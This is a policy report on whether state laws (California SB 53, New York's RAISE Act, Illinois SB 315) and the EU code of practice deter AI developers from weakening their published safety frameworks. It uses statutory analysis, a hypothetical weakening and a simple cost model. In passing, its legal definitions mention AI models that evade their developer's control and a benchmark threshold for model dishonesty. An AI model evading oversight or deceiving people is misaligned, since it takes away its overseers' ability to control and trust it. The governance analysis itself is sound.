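# Whether having to publish a justification deters AI developers from weakening their safety commitments

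## Safety frameworks and laws that require publication without a minimum standard

A safety framework is an AI developer's account of which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, write these documents. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. After the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting in 2024, twelve developers published safety frameworks.

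Safety frameworks were at first voluntary promises. Since 1 January 2026, California has required frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework, follow it, and publish a justification when they materially change it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) credits the California law with inspiring similar ones in New York and Illinois. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for its signatories to have a framework.

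California's statute requires a developer to publish and follow its own safety framework, but it doesn't set a minimum level of protection that every framework must provide. A developer can therefore lawfully weaken a promise it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new text and gives a reason.

### What a framework contains

The core of a framework is a conditional promise. An invented one might read:

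> Before each release, an outside laboratory will test whether our model helps people with no training in biology plan how to produce a dangerous virus. If the model doubles their success rate, we will not release it until our safeguards have withstood attack by expert testers, and we will publish the results.

The doubled success rate is the capability threshold, and the laboratory's trial is the test. The safeguards are the measures that stop the model from giving this help, and the consequence is that the model is not released until those measures work.

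Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, similarly describe the ideal as an "if-then" relationship. When a measure of risk reaches a certain level, a measure of the safeguards has to reach a matching level, and a developer that cannot meet it should pause development or deployment. They say a complete framework should also include a process for finding risks that nobody has listed yet, state the maximum risk the company will accept, and name the people who decide and the people who check them.

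Real frameworks are much less definite than the invented promise. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young field, as the researchers concede. But a company that adopted every leading practice already present in any rival's framework would score 54%, so the field's immaturity can't fully explain the low scores. Vague wording is part of the problem, since most of the frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as a pause.

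### What counts as a weakening

A weakening is a change that makes a commitment narrower, less binding, harder to trigger or less consequential, or that removes it. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traces individual commitments from one version of a framework to the next and distinguishes six ways in which a commitment can move. Applied to the invented promise, they look like this:

- Scope, or what the commitment covers. The developer might exempt smaller versions of a model that it has already tested.
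- Trigger, the result or event that sets the commitment off. A doubled success rate could become a tripled one.
- Actor. The developer's own staff could take over the test from the outside laboratory.
- Strength of obligation. "We will not release it" could become "we aim not to release it".
- Disclosure. The developer could publish a summary, or show the results only to a regulator.
- Consequence. The developer could release the model under extra monitoring where it had promised to hold it back.

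Google DeepMind changed one threshold in its framework between versions 2.0 and 3.0. In version 2.0, the threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, with the result that progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, it covers a model that "has been used" in this way, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The new wording no longer covers a model that could have this effect but has not yet had it. It also omits the baseline years and the factor of two, which was only an example, so readers will struggle to tell when a model has crossed the threshold.

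Meta's framework is the clearest case of a change in consequence, meaning what the developer commits to do at a given risk level. Meta changed its response to a model in its "high" risk category from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The new text also requires strong evidence that the mitigations resist attack, so the change arguably both weakened and strengthened the commitment. Zhu counts such mixed changes as weakenings and flags them, though a more generous reader could dispute that choice.

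Zhu ranks the strength of obligation in four levels. The strongest includes "will", "must", "commit to" and plain descriptions of current practice ("we test every model"). The second includes "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to", the third "may", "could" and "consider", and the weakest "recommend" and "encourage". In one of Zhu's examples, a safety case (a structured argument that a model is acceptably safe) "will be updated through red-teaming", meaning attacks by testers. After the revision, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary".

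The wording of a commitment affects whether an outsider can show that a developer broke it. A developer breaks "we will test" by not testing. It breaks "we aim to test" only by never seriously trying, which is hard to show from outside, and it cannot break "we may test" at all. So under a law that makes developers comply with their own frameworks, changing "will" to "may" leaves a regulator with no commitment to test that it can enforce, even though the framework still mentions the test.

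Developers can have good reasons to revise a framework. They write frameworks for capabilities that do not exist yet, so some of their first guesses will be poor. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had an earlier version of its framework that allowed a model to be deployed if it was dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK, a threshold few people would want to keep permanently. Anthropic used to schedule a full reassessment after six months of accumulated improvements to a model, and said it used calendar time because it did not yet have a better metric. Knowledge of threats also changes. Stelling and colleagues point out that new attack methods or better tools built around a model can make old safeguards inadequate even if the model does not change.

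Zhu codes the later versions of both the xAI and the Anthropic commitments as weakened, because xAI replaced a numerical criterion with a qualitative one and Anthropic's new reporting schedule has no equivalent of one of the old triggers. That seems right about the direction of the changes, but it leaves open whether either company made a mistake. To judge that, outsiders need to know what changed and why, and Stelling and colleagues argue that without change logs and reasons they can't easily tell adaptation from retreat. A duty to publish a justification should help explain why a company revised its commitments, but it helps less in identifying what changed because, as Zhu notes, a reason for a revision is different from a list of the commitments that changed.

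### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, would have required more than publication. A developer would have had to build in the means for a full shutdown and write a safety and security protocol before it began to train a covered model, according to the digest of the bill on LegiPlex. The shutdown requirement was a substantive minimum standard, because a developer could not have met it just by writing a document. A committee also proposed requiring third-party audits from 2028, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The bill would also have made large developers liable for catastrophic harms that their models caused.

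Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also argued that rules for such a new technology had to be adaptable and based on evidence, while methods for dealing with catastrophic risk were still "rapidly evolving". He remained open to regulation, and wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* says instead that he gave in to pressure from the industry.

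On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to advise the state (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), appeared in June 2025. It endorsed no particular bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would publish information about their systems and safety practices, and independent parties would check those claims.

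Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. The text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists ten matters that a framework has to cover. They include the developer's thresholds, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors and its security for unreleased models. For each of them the developer must describe how it "approaches" the matter. The thresholds are those "used by the large frontier developer", and the statute does not fix their level. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, put the bargain simply: the law specifies no standards or methods, but once a company has laid its own down, it has to follow them. (Singer was also a lead writer of the California report.)

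SB 53 addresses only the second of Newsom's two objections. Like the bill he vetoed, it covers only models trained with a very large amount of computing power, and its heavier duties apply only to companies with large revenues. It is adaptable, however, because a developer can revise its framework at any time and must review it at least once a year.

### Why the law leaves the standard to the developer

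Requiring publication is meant to ease what Bommasani and colleagues, borrowing from an international scientific report on AI, call an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may impose useless measures, while one that waits for proof may lose the chance to prevent harm. Developers hold most of the relevant knowledge, and if they have to describe their tests and safeguards, the state can use that information in later rules without committing itself to a standard now. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* likewise describes the plan as starting with transparency and building an evidence base for future regulation.

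This argument is reasonable, but it only bears on when to set a minimum standard. The California report speaks well of building codes, which are so prescriptive that they limit the height of a stair to 7.5 inches, and notes that they haven't stopped anyone from building homes. So the report doesn't oppose minimum standards where people know what those should be. Builders learned this through long trial and error, but Stelling and colleagues warn that AI developers may not be able to do the same with frontier AI, because some of the possible harms are irreversible or global.

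The claim that nobody knew where to set a minimum standard in 2025 is also open to doubt, because California could have started by requiring the practices that at least one developer had already adopted. One could reply that a feasible practice is not necessarily effective, and that the scores of Stelling and colleagues measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment lowers risk.

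A second difficulty concerns the "verify" half of the motto. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that transparency alone "is insufficient" and want independent checks on what companies claim. They draw on the tobacco industry, where companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53 as enacting the working group's recommendations, and an earlier version provided for third-party audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed them shortly before passage. Transformer judged that what remained was more "trust" than "verify", with enforcement dependent on whistleblowers and on whatever incident reports the Attorney General's office could assemble. The legislature seems to have seen the limits of its own approach, since it wrote in the act's findings that "collective safety will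 depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

A disclosure requirement also had enough support to pass. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reported that Meta called the law "a positive step". Anthropic endorsed the final bill, noting that it largely matched what the company already did. Most of the affected companies were already publishing safety policies, though inconsistently. The larger change was that the law made a company's published policy binding for as long as the company kept it in place.

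### A cost or a way out

That last condition is where the justification matters, and there are two plausible accounts of what it does.

Publishing a reason for weakening a commitment may expose a developer to damaging scrutiny, because employees, journalists, customers and investors can read the reason and find it unconvincing. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly where their reputation affects recruitment or their relations with regulators. Transformer notes that published policies could also help a judge or jury decide what counts as reasonable care in AI development. A developer that expects criticism or legal consequences might keep a commitment it would otherwise have dropped, or weaken it less.

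On another view, a duty to publish a justification lets developers lawfully avoid their commitments. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but not for weakening it. A company that expects to breach a commitment can therefore weaken it first and publish a few paragraphs about new evidence or its competitors' behaviour. The law does not require the reasons to be good. Publishing its reasons at length did not stop Anthropic from removing its unilateral promise to pause in 2026.

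## What the law requires when a developer changes its framework

California's duty to publish a justification is one sentence in SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). How much it requires depends on the surrounding provisions, most of which are in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. That section makes a developer's framework binding and then regulates changes to it.

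### California's section 22757.12, in order

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on its website. The duty covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, have revenue above $500 million.

The legally binding framework may be narrower than the document a company puts online. The California Legislature defined a framework as a set of protocols for managing "catastrophic risks". A risk qualifies only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without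 meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. If a company's document also promises to test models for political manipulation, that promise probably lies outside the legal framework, and the company could delete it without giving a reason.

A framework must describe how the developer approaches "revisiting and updating" it, including any criteria that trigger an update. A developer can use this description to bind itself. If it promises in its framework that the board will vote on every change, or that the public will get 60 days' notice, and then skips the vote or the notice, it fails to comply with its own framework. But the law doesn't require any such promise, and a developer that made one could presumably remove it by following the promised procedure.

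Each year, the developer must "review and, as appropriate, update" its framework, so it may leave the text unchanged and publish nothing about the review.

A developer that "makes a material modification" to its framework must publish the modified framework and "a justification for that modification within 30 days". The Act defines twelve terms, but "material modification" is not one of them. The phrase also appears in the definition of a frontier model, but there it refers to further training of a model, not edits to a document. Developers must describe how they decide whether a model has changed enough to need new disclosures, but they don't have to describe how they decide whether a change to the framework is material, so each developer initially decides that for itself.

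A company that replaces "we will not release it" with "we aim not to release it" could hardly call the edit immaterial. Google DeepMind's removal of the baseline years and the example figure from one of its thresholds is more debatable, since the company could present it as tidying. A series of small edits, none of them material alone, is also hard to classify. Courts must construe the Act liberally in favour of its purposes, and the legislature declared that it intended "to create more transparency". On that basis, a court should probably treat a change as material if it alters when the company would hold back a model. If a change is immaterial, the developer still has to keep its current framework online but does not have to publish a justification.

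The start of the 30 days is also uncertain. They presumably run from the day the developer makes the modification, but a company can approve a revision, put it into effect and first rely on it on dates that are weeks apart, and the Act doesn't specify which date counts.

Developers may redact any document they publish under the section, including the justification, where this is "necessary to protect" their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. A developer that redacts must describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as the concern behind it allows. It must also keep the full text for five years, but doesn't have to file it with anyone. New York has the same rule. Agarwal, a practitioner quoted in the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, expects companies to redact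 frameworks more heavily than the reports they publish with each new model, because frameworks deal more with risk assessment and cybersecurity.

The closest thing to a check on the justification's content is a ban on false statements. Frontier developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make one about their compliance with their frameworks. The ban exempts a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so it still covers an unreasonable claim that the developer sincerely believed.

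The ban's effect on a justification depends on the kind of reason a company gives. If a company writes that new tests have shown a safeguard to be unnecessary, and it ran no such tests, the ban plainly applies. It is harder to apply when the stated reason is true but the real motive was a launch date. The Attorney General would then have to argue that the omission misled readers about how the company manages risk, and would probably need internal messages to prove it. The ban therefore deters lying, but a company can comply by being vague. It can write "we have updated this section to reflect our current approach", which contains almost nothing that could be false.

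Under a separate section of the California Legislature's Act, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a compliant document, makes a prohibited statement, or fails to report a safety incident or comply with its own framework. Only the Attorney General can bring the case. For the smallest company that the duty covers, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Part of the ban on false statements also covers smaller frontier developers, but the penalty provision applies only to large ones.

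Employees may be the first to know that a published reason is false. The Act protects staff responsible for managing the risk of safety incidents if they report a suspected violation, such as a false justification, to the Attorney General. Because a weak but honest justification doesn't violate the Act, an employee who objects to a lawful weakening of the framework has this protection only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public.

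### What the duty leaves out

No state official has to approve a change to the framework. The developer has to publish the new framework on its website but doesn't have to send it to an agency. California's Office of Emergency Services does receive summaries of developers' assessments of the risk from using their models internally.

The law also sets no waiting period. A developer can put a change into effect the day it approves it and wait up to 30 days to disclose it, so outsiders have no guaranteed chance to object while the old commitment still stands.

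The law also contains no test of whether the reason is adequate. The Attorney General could perhaps argue that a notice giving no reason is not "a justification", so the developer has failed to publish a compliant document. But a reason such as "Our competitors do not do this" would be enough. The developer need not show that the change does not increase risk, give evidence for its claims or explain why it rejected a milder change.

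The developer also doesn't have to list what it changed. A justification "for that modification" presumably has to mention the modification, but a company that rewrites its whole framework can give one general reason for dozens of edits. Section 22757.12 doesn't require the developer to keep the old version online, so anyone who wants to compare the two versions needs a saved copy.

Finally, the law doesn't set a minimum for how strict a framework must be. Thresholds are one of the ten matters it must cover, so deleting that section would leave it incomplete, but a company could raise the thresholds as far as it liked. It could probably even replace a promise of outside testing with a statement that it uses outside testers when it sees fit, since that also describes an approach.

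### A weakening in March 2027

The invented promise about dangerous viruses from the previous section shows how these rules fit together. Suppose that the company that made it acts as follows:

- 1 March 2027: The company's leadership approves a revised framework, with immediate effect. The revision allows release under extra monitoring while the expert testers are still at work. The old text stays on the website.
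- 10 March: The outside laboratory has found that the new model doubles the success rate, and the expert testers have got past the safeguards. The company releases the model anyway.
- 31 March, day 30: The company publishes the revised framework with a justification. It writes that competitors already offer models with similar abilities, so holding this one back would not reduce the risk.

Approving the revision on 1 March is lawful, unless the old framework laid down a procedure for changes that the company ignored.

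The release on 10 March is harder to judge, because the California Legislature did not specify whether the old or the new text binds a developer before the new text is published. The company would argue that the new text does. Under the statute, a developer modifies its framework first and publishes it afterwards, which suggests that the revised framework can take effect before it is public. The deadline for publishing also runs from the modification, which would be odd if a change could take effect only on publication.

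The Attorney General could reply that the company must comply with and publish the *same* framework, and that on 10 March the only framework it had published was the old one. If an unpublished text could replace it, the company could spend up to 30 days following rules that nobody outside the company can check, which fits badly with the law's declared purpose of transparency. The company seems to have a slightly stronger case on the law's wording, but the Attorney General has the stronger case on its purpose, so a cautious lawyer would advise the company to publish the new framework before releasing the model.

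If the old text still binds the company, the release violates its framework and the company faces a penalty of up to $1 million. The Act doesn't specify whether each additional day on the market would count as another violation.

Even if the new text binds, the company has to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model on 10 March. The report must summarise the company's risk assessments under the framework, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework. If the company says in the report that it met its framework while its website still shows the old one, readers will take the statement to refer to the old text, and it looks misleading. The company can avoid this by disclosing in the report that it has revised the framework. So when a company weakens a commitment in order to release a model, less may stay hidden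 during the 30-day period than it first seems. A change that affects only models in internal use could stay hidden for the full period, because internal use does not require a public report.

Publication on 31 March is on time. If the claim about competitors is true, the company has done all that the justification duty requires. Nobody has to judge whether the claim is a good reason to release the model. If the company's own tests showed that its model gives far more help than any competitor's, the justification would be false and the company could face a penalty.

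Outsiders would struggle to check whether the company revised the framework before or after releasing the model, because it doesn't have to publish the date of the revision. If it released the model on 10 March and revised the framework on 12 March, it would clearly have broken its promise, but the documents on its website on 31 March could look exactly the same as if it had revised the framework first. Outsiders would need internal records to tell which came first.

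The company could also have avoided the dispute by posting the new framework and its justification on the morning of 10 March and releasing the model that afternoon. That would be lawful whichever version of the framework binds in the interval. The ambiguity affects whether the public hears of a weakening before the release, but the company may weaken the promise under either reading.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

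New York's legislature copied the justification duty almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same undefined trigger, 30-day deadline, and rules on redactions and false statements. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version on 19 December 2025 and the amended one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text dropped an earlier requirement that developers publish their safety plans before releasing a model, as the IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reported. That requirement might have settled the question about 10 March, depending on how it treated revisions.

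New York's law requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each of the ten matters, while California's requires only a description of its approach. That wording gives New York's Attorney General a better argument against a revision that replaces a specific procedure with a vague one, although a developer could still describe a weak procedure in detail. New York also set up an office within its Department of Financial Services that can make rules. The New York State Senate's text of the law allows that office to consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks, and the office's general power to implement the law might extend to defining a material modification.

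Illinois followed when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as the third state law built on the same template. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the 30-day justification duty but doesn't require developers to have a framework until 1 January 2028. From then on, they must also hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance, including with the framework and the justification duty. The engrossed bill, an earlier version of the Act, set the same maximum penalties as New York's law and left enforcement to the Attorney General alone.

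The European Union took a different approach with the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary document that companies can sign and then use to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Signatories commit to recording any update to their framework in a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated", with a version number and the date of the change.

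| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the framework duty | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | On signing; final code published 10 July 2025 |
| Trigger | Material modification, undefined | Material modification, undefined | Material modification, undefined | Any update |
| What the developer provides | New text and a justification | New text and a justification | New text and a justification | New text and a changelog of how and why, with version number and date |
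| Deadline | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | Five business days after the developer confirms the update |
| Recipient | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The EU's AI Office, without redactions |
| Standard for the framework | Describe the approach to ten matters | Describe in detail the handling of the same ten matters | Describe the approach to the same ten matters | "At least state-of-the-art" |
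| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation (engrossed bill) | Comes from the AI Act, not the code |

The state duties overlap, so a large developer operating in all three states can meet them with one publication. A false justification could break all three laws. From 2028, a company with no earlier violations would then risk $3 million in total, if Illinois kept the penalties in the engrossed bill.

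Unlike the state laws, the EU code covers any update, so the company in the example could not avoid the changelog by calling its change immaterial. The changelog would also include the date that California doesn't require. If the company confirmed its revision on Monday 1 March, the AI Office would have the unredacted text by 8 March, two days before the release.

The code may in effect impose a waiting period. A signatory must have "confirmed the Framework" at least two weeks before it places a model on the market. If that rule covers revised frameworks, the company could not release its model in the EU under the new text until 15 March. But the rule appears in the measure on creating a framework, and a separate measure covers updates, so the rule may apply only to a company's first version.

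The code also comes closer than the state laws to setting a minimum level of protection. Signatories commit to keeping their frameworks "at least state-of-the-art", and they have to define and justify their criteria for acceptable risk. If a company judges the risk from a model unacceptable, it has to add safeguards and assess the risk again. A developer that dropped a protection the rest of the industry had adopted would have trouble meeting the "state-of-the-art" standard. But each company still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and because "state-of-the-art" depends on what other developers do, the standard would be less effective if the whole industry weakened its protections than if one company did.

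The Wikipedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI as the American signatories of the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the framework commitments. Meta is not on the list. A company that doesn't sign is still subject to the AI Act, because the code is only one way to demonstrate compliance, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* explains. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

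The public may see less of an update under the EU code than the AI Office does. The measures on updating a framework and notifying the Office do not require a developer to publish the changelog, and under the European Commission's text, confidentiality rules still apply to what developers send to the Office. If a signatory is also a large developer under California's law, it must still publish its new framework and a justification when the change is material. The AI Office could then have a dated account of how the framework changed, while the public has the new text, possibly with redactions, and the reason the company chose to give.

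## When having to give a reason should deter a change

Nobody has to approve a developer's reason for weakening its framework, so the duty to publish one can deter only indirectly. It may draw attention to the weakening and so make it more damaging to the developer. It may also lead executives to decide differently, if they think harder about a change they know they will have to defend in public.

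### A model of the developer's choice

The simple model below illustrates how having to publish a justification affects what a developer loses by weakening a safety commitment. The model is original to this report, and its values are invented to show which quantities matter. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real company.

Take a developer that would gain B from a weakening, perhaps because it could release a model three months sooner. If the law didn't require a reason, the developer could post the new text without comment. The people who can hurt it (customers, investors, regulators and the staff it wants to keep) would notice with probability q₀, and the developer would then lose S in business and reputation. The expected cost of the weakening is:

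q₀ × S

With the duty, the chance that these people notice changes to q₁, which is normally higher. But they also get to read the developer's reason, and a persuasive reason removes a share m of the loss. The developer takes on some legal exposure too, E, because a false or missing justification could lead to a penalty. The expected cost becomes:

q₁ × S × (1 − m) + E

The duty deters a weakening only if B lies between these two losses. If B is smaller than both, the developer would have kept its commitment even without the law. If B is larger than both, the developer weakens the commitment anyway.

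Suppose that S is 100, B is 20, q₀ is 0.1 and E is 0.5. For q₁, 0.36 is a convenient value, because Zhu found that developers' own accounts clearly identified 36% of the material changes to their commitments. (The match is loose, since an account can identify a change that no customer ever reads about.)

Without the duty to publish a justification, the developer loses 10 and gains 20 by weakening its commitment, so it goes ahead. With the duty, a fairly weak reason that removes 30% of the loss leaves a total loss of 0.36 × 100 × 0.7 + 0.5 = 25.7, so the developer keeps its commitment. If the reason removes 60% of the loss, the total is only 14.9 and the developer weakens its commitment. The developer is deterred unless its reason removes more than about 46% of the loss.

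In one respect this is desirable, because some weakenings are sensible, and a good law should let developers make changes easily when they have sound reasons and deter them when they don't. But m measures how persuasive a reason is, and a bad reason can be persuasive. The duty deters bad changes without deterring good ones only to the extent that readers can tell good reasons from bad, and they often lack the test results they would need.

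The outcome also depends on q₁. If the developer wrote one general justification for dozens of edits, as California seems to allow, the chance that anyone noticed this change might rise only to 0.25. The cost with the weak reason would then be 18, low enough for the developer to go ahead despite having done little to persuade anyone.

### Changes that everyone would notice anyway

If a commitment is famous, though, journalists and researchers would spot its removal without the developer's help. Let q₀ be 0.9 and q₁ be 1, and keep the weak reason that removes 30% of the loss. By weakening the commitment, the developer loses 90 without the duty and 70.5 with it. A developer that stood to gain 80 would therefore weaken the commitment if it had to explain the change, but not if it had to make the change silently.

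Having to publish a reason makes this kind of change less damaging to the developer, because it draws almost no new attention to the change while the reason still softens the reaction. A reason that removes little more than a tenth of the loss is enough to leave the developer better off than it would be without the duty. For the obscure change in the first example, the reason would have to remove about 74% of the loss.

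However, a developer can publish a reason whether or not the law requires one. A company facing a loss of 90 would surely explain itself voluntarily and reduce the loss to about 70, so the duty would add only the 0.5 of legal exposure. The duty therefore reduces the loss from a conspicuous weakening only if a required justification works better than a voluntary one. It might, if the company can tell critics that it followed the legal procedure, or if the duty pushes reluctant managers to write a defence they would otherwise skip. Neither effect looks large. It seems more likely that the duty does little to deter or encourage the weakening of famous commitments, and that it most deters changes that few people would find on their own but many would dislike if they did.

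### Small fines and weakening rivals

If one unit in the model stands for $1 million, the maximum penalty for one violation under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, then an E of 0.5 is equivalent to a 50% chance of that fine. This overstates the expected penalty, because an honest justification does not violate the law, even if it is weak. If the $1 million fine were certain, the cost of the weakening with the persuasive reason would still rise only from 14.9 to 15.4, below the gain of 20. The expected penalty would have to reach $5.6 million to deter the change.

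A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue earns $1 million in less than 11 minutes. The gain from an earlier release presumably grows with a company's sales, but the cap on the fine is fixed. The fine therefore matters less as developers grow, and most of the deterrence has to come from S, the loss that other people impose.

S depends on what rivals do. A customer who objects to a weakening can punish the developer by leaving only if a stricter supplier exists. The same goes for a safety researcher who threatens to leave for another developer. Suppose the main rivals have already dropped the same commitment, and S falls from 100 to 50. With the weak reason, the cost of the weakening is now 13.1, and the developer goes ahead.

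| Case | Cost without the duty | Cost with the duty | A weakening that gains 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure change, weak reason | 10 | 25.7 | Deterred by the duty |
| Obscure change, persuasive reason | 10 | 14.9 | Goes ahead |
| Obscure change, weak reason, rivals have weakened too | 5 | 13.1 | Goes ahead |
| Famous commitment, weak reason | 90 | 70.5 | Deterred without the duty |

At the values used here, deterrence fails once S drops below about 77, so S does not have to halve. Rivals that have already weakened the same commitment also give a company a better reason, since "our competitors no longer do this" becomes true and easy to check. The first company to weaken a commitment loses the most, and each one that follows loses less and has a stronger justification. The whole industry could weaken its commitments in this way, with each company publishing an honest justification.

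Some developers may not need to give a reason. If a framework contains a competitor clause, which lets the developer relax its safeguards because of what rivals have released, the developer can relax them without modifying the framework, so the justification duty probably doesn't apply. It would have applied when the developer added the clause, if the law was in force by then.

### Thinking before a decision and defending it afterwards

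The model assumes that a company knows what it would gain and lose, and compares the two. Real executives have to guess at both, often under pressure from a launch date, and a duty to explain might affect how carefully they guess. Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify oneself to others accountability, and have studied how it affects judgment. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed a large body of this research to examine when accountability reduces bias, leaves it unchanged or makes it worse.

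An earlier experiment is relevant to the timing of a justification. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some participants answered anonymously. The others learned at the start that they would have to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. The researchers told them that this person was liberal or conservative, or told them nothing about the person.

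The researchers also had half of the participants write down their thoughts on each issue before marking their position on a set of scales, and the other half do so afterwards. Scorers then rated the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric scored 1. Someone who wrote about feeling torn between the horror of certain crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person scored 3.

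Among people who thought before taking a position, those who expected to face a stranger of unknown views averaged 2.05 for complexity of thought, against 1.56 for those who answered anonymously. The first group seem to have tried to anticipate objections from every side. Among people who had already taken a position, those who expected to face the stranger averaged 1.39, against 1.64 for those who answered anonymously. The people expecting to meet the stranger spent their effort on reasons why they were right. Taking a position didn't make people's thoughts simpler unless they also expected to defend it.

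Every accountable participant knew from the start that they would have to justify themselves. They differed in whether they did their thinking before or after they committed themselves.

A 30-day duty to explain resembles both arrangements. A large developer knows about the duty long before it considers any particular change, so it can think about the objections in advance. But the law requires the justification only after the change. If the leadership approves a weaker framework and then gives the policy staff a month to write the justification, the company is in the position of the participants who marked the scales first, with a decision to defend and no reason to look for its flaws. A company whose board reads a draft justification before it votes is much closer to the arrangement that produced more complex thought. California law permits either, but the 30 days make it convenient to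 write the justification after the decision.

Even a justification drafted before the vote may come too late to deter a change. If the company has already promised customers the new model, its executives have in effect committed themselves before anyone consults the framework. Tetlock and colleagues cite a similar situation in a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, where decision makers put the most additional money into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

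The effect also depends on what the decision maker knows about the audience. Participants who thought first and expected to meet a liberal gave more liberal opinions than the anonymous group (5.48 against 4.80 on a seven-point scale), and those who expected a conservative gave more conservative ones (4.36). A developer has a fair idea of what its readers think, so it may adjust to them instead of examining the question. That could help if it cares most about safety researchers and regulators, because it might keep a commitment it would otherwise have dropped, but it could hurt if the developer cares most about investors who want faster releases.

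*Do the Right Thing* found this kind of adjustment among account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies, who took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to stress the most accurate information, but it could also lead them to stress whatever was acceptable to the groups they felt they had to answer to.

People may adjust to an audience only temporarily. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) about "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards their audience's view and snap back once the audience has gone. A developer might keep a commitment while reporters are asking about it and weaken it after they stop asking.

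These experiments support only modest conclusions about companies. An average score of 2.05 out of 7 still indicates rather simple thinking. The participants gave opinions on public issues in a single session with no money at stake, whereas lawyers, engineers and executives review a framework revision over weeks. A company that thinks in more complex ways could also weigh every objection carefully and weaken its commitment anyway. However, the finding about order is a reason to doubt that an explanation due after the decision will improve it much.

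### Advisers who had to disclose a conflict of interest

If having to write a reason doesn't itself change the company's decision, the duty has to rely on readers, who will be given a reason written by a company that profits from the change. Research on conflicts of interest offers some evidence about how people treat such statements and how having to make a disclosure affects the person making it.

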